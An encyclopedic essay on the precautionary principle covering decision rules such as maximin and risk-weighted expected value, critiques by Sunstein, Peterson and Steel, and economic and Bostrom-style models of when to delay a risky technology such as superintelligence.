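Maximin also requires people to agree on which outcome is worst, and they may not be able to if one option threatens a species and the other threatens jobs. They must exclude far-fetched scenarios too, and Hansson finds it difficult to draw that line in a principled way. This is a serious difficulty for Gardiner's fourth condition, because once ruin counts as realistic, its probability makes no further difference, and nearly everything depends on where the line falls. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking whether scientific arguments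 support the threat, for example because it resembles known cases or fits what scientists already understand. Regulators can check this. But Resnik accepts that a threat can be plausible in this sense and still almost certain not to happen, and under maximin such a threat would be enough to stop the building.

Hansson's last limit is that the answer depends on how people divide up the decision, since several cautious choices can together leave the world less safe. For example, fifty countries might each refuse to host a vaccine trial because the worst outcome for each is a death among its volunteers. If they all followed maximin in this way, the world would have no vaccine when an epidemic came.

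### Two reasons for pessimism

The philosopher Lara Buchak wants to give bad outcomes more weight without ignoring good ones. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she distinguishes two reasons for doing so that people often confuse.

One argument is based on ambiguity aversion. When people can't give an outcome a precise probability, they decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Suppose the government in the payoff example knows only that the chance of ruin is between 1% and 20%. If it is strongly averse to ambiguity, it will use 20%, which makes building worth −120, and decide not to build. If the range is 1% to 5%, it will use 5%, which makes building worth 45, and decide to build. With no information, it would treat ruin as certain, which gives the same answer as maximin.

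The other reason is risk avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. The two reasons can lead to different decisions once research settles the probabilities. If scientists establish that the chance of ruin is exactly 5%, a government averse only to ambiguity will build the technology, because the ambiguity is gone. A risk-avoiding government may still refuse, because a one-in-twenty chance of ruin is a lot to impose on people. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* favours risk avoidance as the foundation for the precautionary principle because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter. If that is right, precaution is justified by how bad the outcome would be and who would suffer it, rather than by the scientific uncertainty that the Rio and Wingspread texts emphasise.

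Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, works this out mathematically. Ordinary expected value multiplies each improvement over the worst outcome by the probability of getting at least that much. In her "risk-weighted" version, a function r of that probability replaces the probability itself. For the payoff example the value of building becomes

−1,000 + r(1 − p) × 1,100.

If the function r leaves the probability unchanged, the calculation gives ordinary expected value. If r squares the probability, good outcomes count for less, so a 90% chance of success gets a weight of only 81%. A higher power represents a more cautious decision-maker.

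| Rule | Build if the chance of ruin is below |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 8.2% |
| Risk-weighted, r squares the probability | 4.2% |
| Risk-weighted, r raises it to the power 2.5 | 3.4% |
| Maximin | Never, if ruin is realistic |

With a power of 2.5, the worse half of the possibilities gets nearly five times the weight of the better half. Buchak thinks this is close to the limit of reasonable caution, though she calls her figures very speculative. Maximin is beyond that limit. Someone who values success in music ten times as much as success in law, and has a 98% chance of succeeding in music, would be too cautious if she chose law. On this view, a government can reasonably double its caution, or somewhat more, but it can't reasonably refuse a large benefit because of a tiny risk.

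Buchak thinks that people may reasonably hold a wide range of attitudes to risk, so she needs a reason for giving the worst outcome so much extra weight. She argues that when a decision affects others and we don't know how much risk they would accept, we should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. For example, a driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken must ask her passengers before driving them, but she needn't ask before making them late by repairing the belts. We know least about the attitudes of future people, so policies that mainly affect them should be very cautious.

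She illustrates this with invented figures for climate policy. Unrestricted emissions bring a 5% chance of severe warming, which counts as −10,000 for future people, and otherwise a gain of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance to 1% but reduces the gain to 0. The expected values for future people are −25 without limits and −100 with them, so a risk-neutral person would reject the limits. With the power of 2.5, the values become about −764 without limits and −248 with them, which makes the limits much the better option.

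Buchak admits that she can't explain why a person may complain that we took too much risk on their behalf but not that we took too little. The seatbelt case seems clear partly because being late does so little harm. A passenger who missed an operation because of the repair would also have a complaint. With many technologies, the future people who would suffer from a disaster would also go without the benefits if the technology were held back, and it is less obvious that they would all want the most cautious choice.

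### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein is better known for arguing that strong precaution forbids every option, but he has defended two narrower principles. Under his irreversible-harm principle, people should be willing to pay something to avoid a step they can't take back, because they may learn more before they have to commit. Economists can model the value of keeping an option open. But almost every choice is irreversible in some respect. Delaying a new drug, for example, can be as irreversible as cutting down an ancient forest, because patients may die while they wait. Irreversibility can justify extra caution only where the loss is serious and delay would not cause an equally permanent one.

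*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons to guard against the worst case when the harm could be catastrophic. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians delay precautions that have immediate costs and benefits far in the future. And for some dangers, nobody can assign a probability.

The first two grounds require no departure from expected value. In the payoff example, a 10% chance of ruin makes building worth −10 on average, so a minister who builds because disaster is "unlikely" has made a mistake that a precautionary rule could correct. But Sunstein has also argued that people support the precautionary principle because they tend to dwell on how bad a harm would be and neglect how improbable it is. A rule that always adds weight to the worst outcome would correct the minister's mistake but make this neglect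 of probability worse. Buchak replies that giving extra weight to bad outcomes needn't be an error, although she agrees that people are poor at estimating probabilities. Only the third ground, the absence of probabilities, supports a rule that goes beyond calculating expected value correctly, and it has the same problems as Gardiner's first condition.

### The argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, and four co-authors argued in a 2014 paper that ruin differs in kind from other losses because nobody can recover from it. A gambler whose bets are profitable on average will still almost certainly be ruined if he plays for long enough and each round carries a small chance of losing everything. If an activity carries a chance p of ruin each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With an annual risk of one in a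 thousand, the chance of surviving is about 37% over a thousand years and less than 1% over five thousand.

Taleb and his co-authors argued that the precautionary principle should apply only to harm that can spread through a whole system and can't be undone. A local accident, however terrible, leaves other people able to recover and learn from it. They thought genetically modified crops posed a risk of ruin, but small-scale nuclear power did not.

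The way repeated risks add up explains better than maximin why some bad outcomes deserve special treatment. It also shows why a risk that seems acceptable once may be unacceptable when taken repeatedly. But this argument depends on the risk being repeated and not shrinking much. If the annual risk began at one in a thousand and halved every year as engineers learned from experience, the total risk would always stay below one in five hundred. Going without a technology may also carry a yearly chance of catastrophe, which accumulates in the same way. The formula can't be used to determine whether modified crops could destroy a whole ecosystem, which is a question for biology.

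### Peterson's incoherence result

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that the precautionary principle conflicts with ordinary standards of rational choice. It concerns the principle only as a rule for choosing between options. He divided outcomes into fatal and non-fatal ones, where "fatal" means bad enough to call for precaution, and used only rough comparisons of likelihood. The more general of his two theorems has four assumptions, which Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out:

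- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other act, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for this.
- **Dominance.** If an act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, people should not prefer the other.
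- **Total order.** People can rank all the acts consistently.

Boyer-Kassem illustrates the conflict with an example adapted from Steel. A gamble has four possible results, +10, +5, −5 and −10, each with a probability of 25%, and only −10 is fatal. A second gamble has the same results, but the probabilities of +10 and −10 are 15% each and those of +5 and −5 are 35% each. Both gambles are worth zero on average, so a person who trades gains against dangers in this way will consider them equally good. But the second has a much lower chance of a fatal outcome, so it is better under the precaution assumption, which contradicts the judgment that the two are equally good. Peterson thought that the other assumptions were reasonable and that the precaution assumption had to be rejected, though he allowed that the principle might still guide beliefs or procedures.

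Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof's logic but disputes its assumptions. The proof requires people to know all the possible outcomes, but some of the most important cases for precaution were surprises, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. He also argues that Peterson's version of precaution doesn't match what its supporters mean, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. His most important objection is to the Archimedean condition. If some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can make up for them, the exact balance the condition requires doesn't exist, and a defender of precaution has no reason to accept it. Steel had objected earlier that any exact balance would be arbitrary when people can compare likelihoods only roughly.

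Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that he could answer each objection, and Boyer-Kassem maintained his position in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) then made the result harder to avoid. His version holds even if people can't compare some likelihoods or rank some outcomes, and it doesn't require an exact balance. It replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker one: in at least one choice between two options, the option with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable. This condition contradicts a rule that such an option is never acceptable.

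The contradiction is almost obvious when stated like this, but it shows that a strict defender of precaution has to believe that no benefit, however large, could justify a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe. Few people would accept that for every choice they make. This is less of a problem for milder rules. Buchak's rule still allows a large enough benefit to outweigh a danger, so it is compatible with the standards Peterson used, as long as moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one always counts as an improvement.

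Stewart, drawing on the philosopher Isaac Levi, instead suggests weighing benefits against dangers first and applying precaution afterwards. Decision-makers start with every probability that the evidence permits and keep each option that has the highest expected value on at least one of them. If more than one option remains, they can choose between them using a cautious rule such as maximin. In the payoff example, a government that puts the chance of ruin between 1% and 5% builds, and one that puts it between 10% and 30% holds back, and neither needs a precautionary rule. If the range is 2% to 20%, both options pass the first stage, and under maximin the government holds back. The precautionary rule is needed only when the range includes values both above and below 8.2%.

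## The objection that precaution forbids every option

Few governments have an option as safe as the certain 10 in the payoff example. Delaying a drug or closing a power station may also cause deaths, so a rule against serious risks would seem to forbid the precaution as well as the technology. This is the paralysis objection, one half of Steel's dilemma. The other half is the objection that weak versions of the principle are trivial.

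### Whether weak versions are trivial

Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak versions truisms but thinks they are worth stating because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we were sure it was a problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that opponents of regulation have often pointed to the lack of conclusive proof even when there was already some evidence of harm.

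Steel reads the weak version as ruling out any decision rule under which scientific uncertainty can block action. Suppose officials may take a precaution only after showing that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, they can never take it, so the weak version requires a different procedure. The weak version is therefore not trivial, but it doesn't specify which precaution to take, and anyone who wants a principle that does will need a stronger one.

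### Danger on both sides

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson examined what he called the "catastrophe principle", which requires people to take precautions whenever an activity might, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe. This is the least demanding knowledge condition possible. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets out his argument, which compares the principle to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The usual reply to the wager is that God might, for all anyone knows, punish people who believe for that reason and reward those who follow the evidence.

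The catastrophe principle fails in the same way. Suppose a government bans a new kind of reactor because nobody can rule out a disastrous accident. But nobody can rule out that the ban will cause an energy shortage and then a nuclear war, so the principle also requires the government to lift the ban. The argument is sound, but few supporters of precaution would accept such a loose principle. Of the main texts, the World Charter for Nature comes closest to this principle.

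Sunstein attacks the strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. He grants that the risk must have some scientific plausibility, but he argues that regulation creates plausible risks of its own in two common ways. It can deprive people of benefits, as when lengthy testing keeps a useful drug from patients. It can also push them towards something more dangerous, as when a country bans nuclear power and burns more coal.

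Sunstein wrote in *Precautions & nature* (2008) that the strong principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". One of his examples is arsenic. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the permitted level in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would cost more than $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about 5 to about 112 a year. A precautionary regulator would seem bound to adopt the stricter limit. But in 2001 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even worse water. If the stricter limit could plausibly have that effect, the strong principle forbids that limit too.

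He also explains why so many people find the principle helpful. They notice what they might lose by adopting a new technology more readily than what they lose by going without it, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. Because they see only some of the risks, the principle seems to give them a clear answer.

The payoff example shows what happens to maximin when both options are dangerous. Suppose holding back can also end in ruin, perhaps through an epidemic that the technology would have stopped.

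| Option | If all goes well | If it ends in ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −1,000 |
| Hold back | 10 | −1,000 |

The worst outcome is now the same for both options, so maximin can't be used to choose between them. This is milder than paralysis, because the government may do either. The obvious tie-breaker is to compare the next-worst outcomes. The government would then build, because 100 is better than 10, so the tie-breaker doesn't favour caution. Maximin is also far too sensitive to small changes in the figures. If ruin from the epidemic counted as −1,001, maximin would require building, even if building were much more likely to end in ruin.

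Probabilities would settle the matter. If p is the chance of ruin from building and q the chance of ruin from holding back, building is worth 100 − 1,100p on average and holding back is worth 10 − 1,010q. Building is therefore better when

p < (90 + 1,010q)/1,100.

With q at zero, this is the earlier limit of 8.2%. With q at 5%, the limit rises to about 12.8%.

### Attempts to deny the symmetry

Some defenders reply that Sunstein has attacked a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall points out that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers. He also denies that the risks of acting and not acting are usually balanced. His first point is true of the Rio Declaration but not of the Wingspread Statement. His second answers Sunstein only if people compare the two risks, and the strong version requires regulation for any plausible risk, without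 that comparison.

Others argue that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the deaths a technology causes should count for more than the deaths it would have averted. Steel answers that a government also acts when it passes a regulation. If a ban on nuclear power leads to deaths from coal smoke, the government has helped to cause them. The ban was justified by a duty to protect the public from reactors, which is a duty to prevent harm, and under this argument that duty is weaker than the duty not to do harm.

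The philosopher Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to reduce. On his view, giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and the growth of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. But Steel points out that doctors deciding whether to make this standard practice have no good reason to ignore resistance. Sandin's proposal would make the narrow view that Sunstein complains about part of the principle.

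### Admitting only realistic possibilities

Most philosophers who defend precaution would count only realistic harms, meaning those with enough support from evidence or theory, as Gardiner's fourth condition requires. This rules out the catastrophe principle. Nothing supports the story in which a reactor ban leads to nuclear war, so the government can ignore it. Sunstein's examples are harder to dismiss, since arsenic in a private well, for instance, is a realistic danger if arsenic in tap water is. Steel notes that the contradiction returns whenever the harm from a precaution passes the same threshold of support.

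Somebody also has to decide how much evidence justifies precaution. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, ask whether that amount should depend on how bad the harm would be. If it doesn't, regulators need as much evidence to act against a possible catastrophe as against a nuisance. If it does, somebody must judge how bad the harm is, and people with different interests will judge differently. The extinction of a species of Alaskan salmon is a grave loss to an environmental agency and a minor one to a construction company. If regulators treated a harm as grave whenever anyone considered it grave, they would have to treat almost every harm that way.

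Carter and Peterson also reject an average of everyone's judgments. They think the average would hardly respond to the real damage, because developers always play harms down and agencies always play them up. This seems hasty, since an agency that exaggerates every harm may still rate a poisoned river as worse than a felled tree. But they are right that setting the threshold involves deciding whose losses count, a question scientists can't settle.

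Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, divides the decision into two steps. Regulators first ask whether there are good grounds for taking a threat seriously, however terrible it would be. They accept weaker evidence for worse harms only if the threat passes this first step. Fears that 5G phone networks damage health fail it, because they seem to have no credible scientific basis. The threat from solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might pass, and limited evidence of catastrophe would then be enough to hold the technology back. But its supporters want it as protection against catastrophic warming, so the danger of not using it may pass as well.

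Doubt about the probabilities themselves raises another puzzle. In an example from Carter and Peterson, experts put the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that their estimate is right. Multiplying the two gives one in 100 billion, so the less reliable the experts are, the safer the substance appears. Hopster defends multiplying in this way once people have settled on the worst realistic outcome, because weaker evidence for that outcome makes it less credible.

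For the cancer case, ordinary probability theory gives a better answer. The total risk must include the 99% chance that the estimate is wrong, multiplied by the risk if it is wrong. If that risk is one in a thousand, the total is also about one in a thousand, which is too high to ignore. But people may have no idea what the risk would be if the experts were wrong.

Requiring more evidence before the principle applies would reduce the number of conflicts, but Turner and Hartzell point out that the principle would then no longer apply where the science is uncertain, which is where people wanted it. Hopster leaves the standards to moral, political and scientific debate and accepts that the debate may end in deadlock. Deadlock would be a disagreement between people rather than a contradiction in the principle, but it would still favour the side that wants no change, because whatever is already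 happening continues while they argue.

### Testing the precaution by the same rule

Steel thinks proportionality, defined precisely, can answer the objection. He divides it into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

1. **Choose a version of the principle.** One that Steel favours, quoted by Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, applies when there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity can lead to catastrophe. It requires people to phase out the activity or restrict it significantly.
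2. **Apply it to the activity.** Greenhouse gas emissions could do severe harm to many millions of people. Steel considers this catastrophic, so governments should restrict emissions.
3. **Apply the same version to the precaution.** An effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. Steel sees little basis for calling that an economic catastrophe, so the tax passes.
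4. **Compare costs.** If a carbon tax and a set of detailed regulations both pass and would protect the climate equally well, governments should choose the cheaper one.

The strong version that Sunstein attacked lacks the third step. That step can also rule out a drastic precaution. Steel gives the example of preemptive war, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If every version of the principle that supports the war also counts against it, the precautionary principle can't justify the war.

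Manson, reviewing Steel's book, objected that too much depends on the word "catastrophe", which Steel doesn't define. Most people would agree that millions of ruined lives are a catastrophe and that losing 3.5% of output isn't. But Manson sees no clear way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one, and the answer would be much less obvious if the loss were 20% or 30% of output.

Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, makes the more basic criticism that consistency is a test for a particular precaution, so it can't show which version of the principle to adopt. One government might act only against threats to millions of lives and another against threats to hundreds. Both could find precautions that pass the consistency test but require very different sacrifices. Munthe thinks only an ethical theory about imposing risks could show which government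 is right.

The extended payoff example has the same difficulty. Both options can end in ruin, so a version of the principle that covers every realistic chance of ruin counts against both. Steel's method allows people to try a version that requires stronger evidence. If the evidence that building leads to ruin is stronger than the evidence that an epidemic is coming, a standard set between the two will count only against building. This removes the contradiction, but only because somebody has already compared the two dangers and chosen the standard to match.

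### Many practices instead of one rule

The philosopher Mariam Thalos, who criticised Gardiner's principle in *There is no core to precaution*, would give up the search for a single rule. In her view, each precautionary practice suits a different stage of dealing with a problem, from first facing it to resolving it, and nobody can rank them as weaker or stronger. A ship's crew might post a lookout, slow down in fog and carry lifeboats. These practices don't forbid every option, because none of them is a general rule about which risks the crew may take.

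Steel's objection to views of this kind is that if the practices share something that makes them precautionary, people can state it as a single principle, and if they share nothing, a treaty that calls for precaution has no content. This is a problem for a court that must interpret such a treaty, though a ship's captain can manage without an answer. Good practices can also conflict, which is a more practical weakness. A captain with fog ahead and a storm behind must decide whether to slow down, and she can't work out from a list of practices which danger is greater.

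### Principles that favour innovation

Other critics of precaution start with a presumption in favour of new technology. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004. He valued the freedom to innovate highly and wanted people to count the opportunities lost through a restriction as fully as the direct harms of a technology. Under the principle, anyone who proposes a restriction must justify it and show that it is proportionate. The tenth rule in a list reproduced in *Proactionary principle* (Curry, 2013) is to arrange for decision-makers to revisit the matter once conditions may have changed.

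Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, similarly argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should allow experiments with new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

This is a good rule when people can undo their mistakes. Suppose the government in the original payoff example could withdraw a failed technology and lose only 50. If p is the chance of failure, building would then be worth 100 − 150p on average, which is better than a certain 10 when p is below 60%. The government would also learn things it might not have discovered through further study. When failure means ruin, the limit on p is 8.2%, and nobody can deal with the problem afterwards.

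For errors of that kind, the proactionary principle faces much the same dilemma as precaution. A strict version would forbid people to sacrifice valuable opportunities without proof of harm. Holding back sacrifices the technology's benefits, but building it might destroy every later opportunity, so the strict version counts against both. A milder version that only asks people to include lost opportunities in their calculations avoids the contradiction, but it is about as hard to disagree with as Principle 15.

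Permissionless innovation avoids paralysis because it allows new technologies by default, but that default may be disastrous. Thierer accepts restrictions where the harm is highly probable, immediate, and catastrophic or irreversible. This exception makes his rule resemble a precautionary principle with a very demanding knowledge condition. The exception would probably not cover a 10% chance of ruin, although in the original example that chance is enough to make building a bad bet on average.

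The sociologist Steve Fuller, in an essay quoted by Curry, argues that precaution relies too much on today's science. If a model predicts the end of the world in 50 years, he says, scientists will have replaced the model within 25. Models do change, but so do the ones that predict safety, and a better model comes too late for people who have already suffered irreversible harm.

European institutions have tried to combine precaution with an "innovation principle". The European Risk Forum, an industry-backed think tank, proposed one in 2013. Policymakers would assess how each planned rule might affect innovation. EU governments endorsed the idea in 2016. RECIPES, an EU-funded research project that began in 2019, studied how to reconcile the two principles.

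A weak precautionary principle is compatible with the innovation principle, because both then govern how officials reach a decision. Officials must not use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, or overlook the inventions that a restriction would prevent. It isn't clear how much this adds to the European Commission's guidance of 2000, under which officials were already supposed to examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction. Campaigners such as Corporate Europe Observatory suspect that industry will use the innovation principle to weaken environmental rules. If the precautionary principle creates a presumption for restriction and the innovation principle creates one for approval, the two will conflict, and officials will need a third principle to decide between them.

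### What survives of the objection

The objection defeats any general principle that forbids an option whenever it carries a realistic risk of grave harm, because sometimes every option carries such a risk. It doesn't defeat narrower rules. Sunstein is criticizing the attempt to be precautionary about everything at once. A law that stops companies selling a drug until they have shown it to be safe forbids only the sale, so regulators can follow it without contradiction. Patients may die while they wait for the drug, and the law may therefore be too strict, but it is still coherent.

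To justify putting the burden on one side, legislators still have to compare the dangers of a technology with the dangers of going without it. They can do so cautiously by using Buchak's risk-weighted rule, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes on both sides and so can still rank the options when holding back may also end in ruin. If holding back carries a 5% chance of ruin and the function r squares the probability, then under this rule the government should build only if the chance of ruin from building is below about 9%, compared with 12.8% under expected value.

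## Mathematical models of when to delay a technology

The payoff example gave the government two choices, to build or to hold back, but the government could also build later. A model of that third choice can show which assumptions make a delay worthwhile, and how far the best date to build moves when one of them changes. It can't establish how dangerous a technology is, because the risk estimates are inputs to the model.

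### The value of waiting to learn

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, models a developer who wants to build on a wild area. Nobody can restore the area afterwards, but people may later learn how much it was worth. Building now destroys the chance to act on that knowledge, so the expected benefit of building has to be higher than it would if the area could be restored. Economists call the value of that chance option value, and it exists even for someone with no aversion to risk.

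Suppose the chance of ruin in the payoff example is 5%, which makes building worth 45 on average, and a few years of research would settle whether the technology leads to ruin. A government that waits for the result will build in the 95% of cases where the technology is safe and take the certain payoff of 10 in the rest. Waiting is therefore worth 95.5 on average, so it is better than building now unless the delay itself reduces the average payoff by more than 50.5.

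The result depends on both irreversibility and learning. In the earlier variant where a failed technology causes a loss of only 50, building at once is worth 92.5, and waiting would add just 3. Waiting would only postpone the benefits if the research would reveal nothing, or if people can learn about the danger only by using the technology, as with a side effect too rare to appear in a trial.

Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000) that the prospect of learning doesn't always justify more caution now. In their model, people consume something whose harm builds up, such as a fossil fuel, and later discover how harmful it is. Consuming less now keeps options open. But better-informed people will also cope better with whatever damage they inherit, which is a reason to consume more now. In a standard formula, which reason is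 stronger depends on γ, the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. If people can adjust freely later, the prospect of learning justifies consuming less now when γ is below 1, and consuming more when it is above 1. Economists often use values above 1. The prospect of knowing more later is therefore a good argument against taking a single irreversible step, but a doubtful one for cutting back on something whose harm accumulates gradually.

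### Launching now or never

Delaying some technologies means that people die whom the technology could have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) centres his argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, on these deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to operating on a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it, whereas critics have compared it to Russian roulette.

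His first model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age a little over 30. With it, he assumes everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person who faced that risk for ever would live 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, more years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

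(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This result depends very little on AI. The limit is one minus the ratio of the two life expectancies, so it is high because 1,400 is 35 times 40. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%, and if it added just two years, the limit would be below 5%. Bostrom also allows for improvements in the quality of life. If each year after the launch were worth twice as much as a year now, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

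The model leaves out the possibility of waiting, so the 97% is easy to misread. A patient who would accept a 97% risk rather than have no operation would still be foolish to accept it if a better surgeon were coming next year.

### When safety improves with time

Bostrom therefore lets the launch risk fall as safety research advances. People face a constant yearly hazard of death m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and a lower hazard m₁ after it (1/1,400). The launch risk starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r. Expected remaining life, if the launch comes after t years, is

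E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If that comes out negative, the best date is now. Some of his results are as follows.

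| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly improves, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls.

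Other assumptions change the best delay. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, distant centuries count for less and launching early becomes less attractive. With a 50% initial risk falling 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. Doubling the quality of life after the launch shortens the delay again. Bostrom then accounts for the possibility that people may value a tenth century of life less than a first, using a degree of risk aversion taken from health economics. With all three adjustments, the best delay is 1.1 years for a 20% risk falling 10% a year, and 8.4 years for a 50% risk.

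If safety improves by 10% a year, the launch in this version still carries a chance of extinction of about 18% in the first case and 21% in the second. Even if the initial risk is 99%, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 22%.

The constant hazard of 2.5% gives the right average remaining life, 40 years, but overstates deaths in the near term. It implies that one person in forty will die next year. At 170,000 deaths a day in a world of about 8 billion people, the true figure is nearer 0.8%, because most people now alive will die decades from now. This matters because the loss from a short wait depends on the death rate during the wait. Using 0.8% in the same condition for the best date, with a 20% risk falling 10% a year, raises the delay from eight months to roughly ten years. The go/no-go limit doesn't change, since it depends only on the averages, but the case for launching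 within months is much weaker.

### Pausing late rather than early

The pace of safety research might also change over time. Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. Researchers could then study the system and use it to help them, so he assumes rapid progress at first, followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for the following year, and slowly after that. The best pause before deployment is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

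If developers could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan at either of those risks would be to get it immediately and pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By his figures, the burst of progress cuts the risk by nearly half during that pause. Someone who started with a 50% risk would therefore launch at a risk of about 26%, whereas waiting the original five years and then pausing would have lowered it to about 20%. Hurrying thus means accepting more risk so that fewer people die in the meantime. The plan also depends on the size of the burst, which is an assumption. If studying a finished system were no more productive than studying its predecessors, there would be no special reason to save the pause for the end.

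In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and researchers test the system as they make it safer. A riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, instead of setting a launch date in advance. This is another example of option value. As Bostrom notes, the option has value only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

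He draws no policy from the models, because nobody controls the date. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, shift the work to less scrupulous developers, or become a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it might cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in ability. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead by pausing, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He does not assign probabilities to these possibilities, and he grants that a campaign for a pause could also help, for instance by attracting money for safety research.

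### Whose survival counts

All these models take a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the people who might exist later. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* used the impersonal view and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. It also considered a person-affecting version of utilitarianism. Reflective Disequilibrium's *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) discusses that version and points out that life extension makes the stakes enormous on it too, since people alive now might live for a very long time.

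A simplified example, with invented figures and not taken from Bostrom's paper, isolates the difference. (Earlier timing models that he cites have the same structure.) The launch risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. The only aim is to maximise the chance of surviving to a successful launch, so years lived before it count for nothing. If h is the background hazard, the chance after waiting t years is

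e^(−ht) × (1 − 0.2e^(−0.1t)).

If p is the current launch risk, waiting a little longer helps as long as the fall in that risk, 0.1p, is greater than the loss to the background hazard, h(1 − p). The best time to launch is when p has fallen to h/(h + 0.1).

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Launch risk then | Chance of reaching a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1.0% | 96% |
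| 0.5% | 14 years | 4.8% | 89% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9.1% | 84% |
| 2.5% | None | 20% | 80% |

Bostrom's figure for the hazard to an individual is 2.5%. A hazard of 0.1% might represent the chance that something other than AI will destroy humanity, since ordinary deaths don't threaten the species as long as children are born. For humanity, waiting 30 years raises the chance of success from 80% to 96%. For the individual, the same wait lowers it from 80% to 47%, mainly because he is likely to be dead by then. Both calculations make the same assumptions about the technology and how fast it is becoming safer, but they differ in whether the background hazard is to an individual or to humanity.

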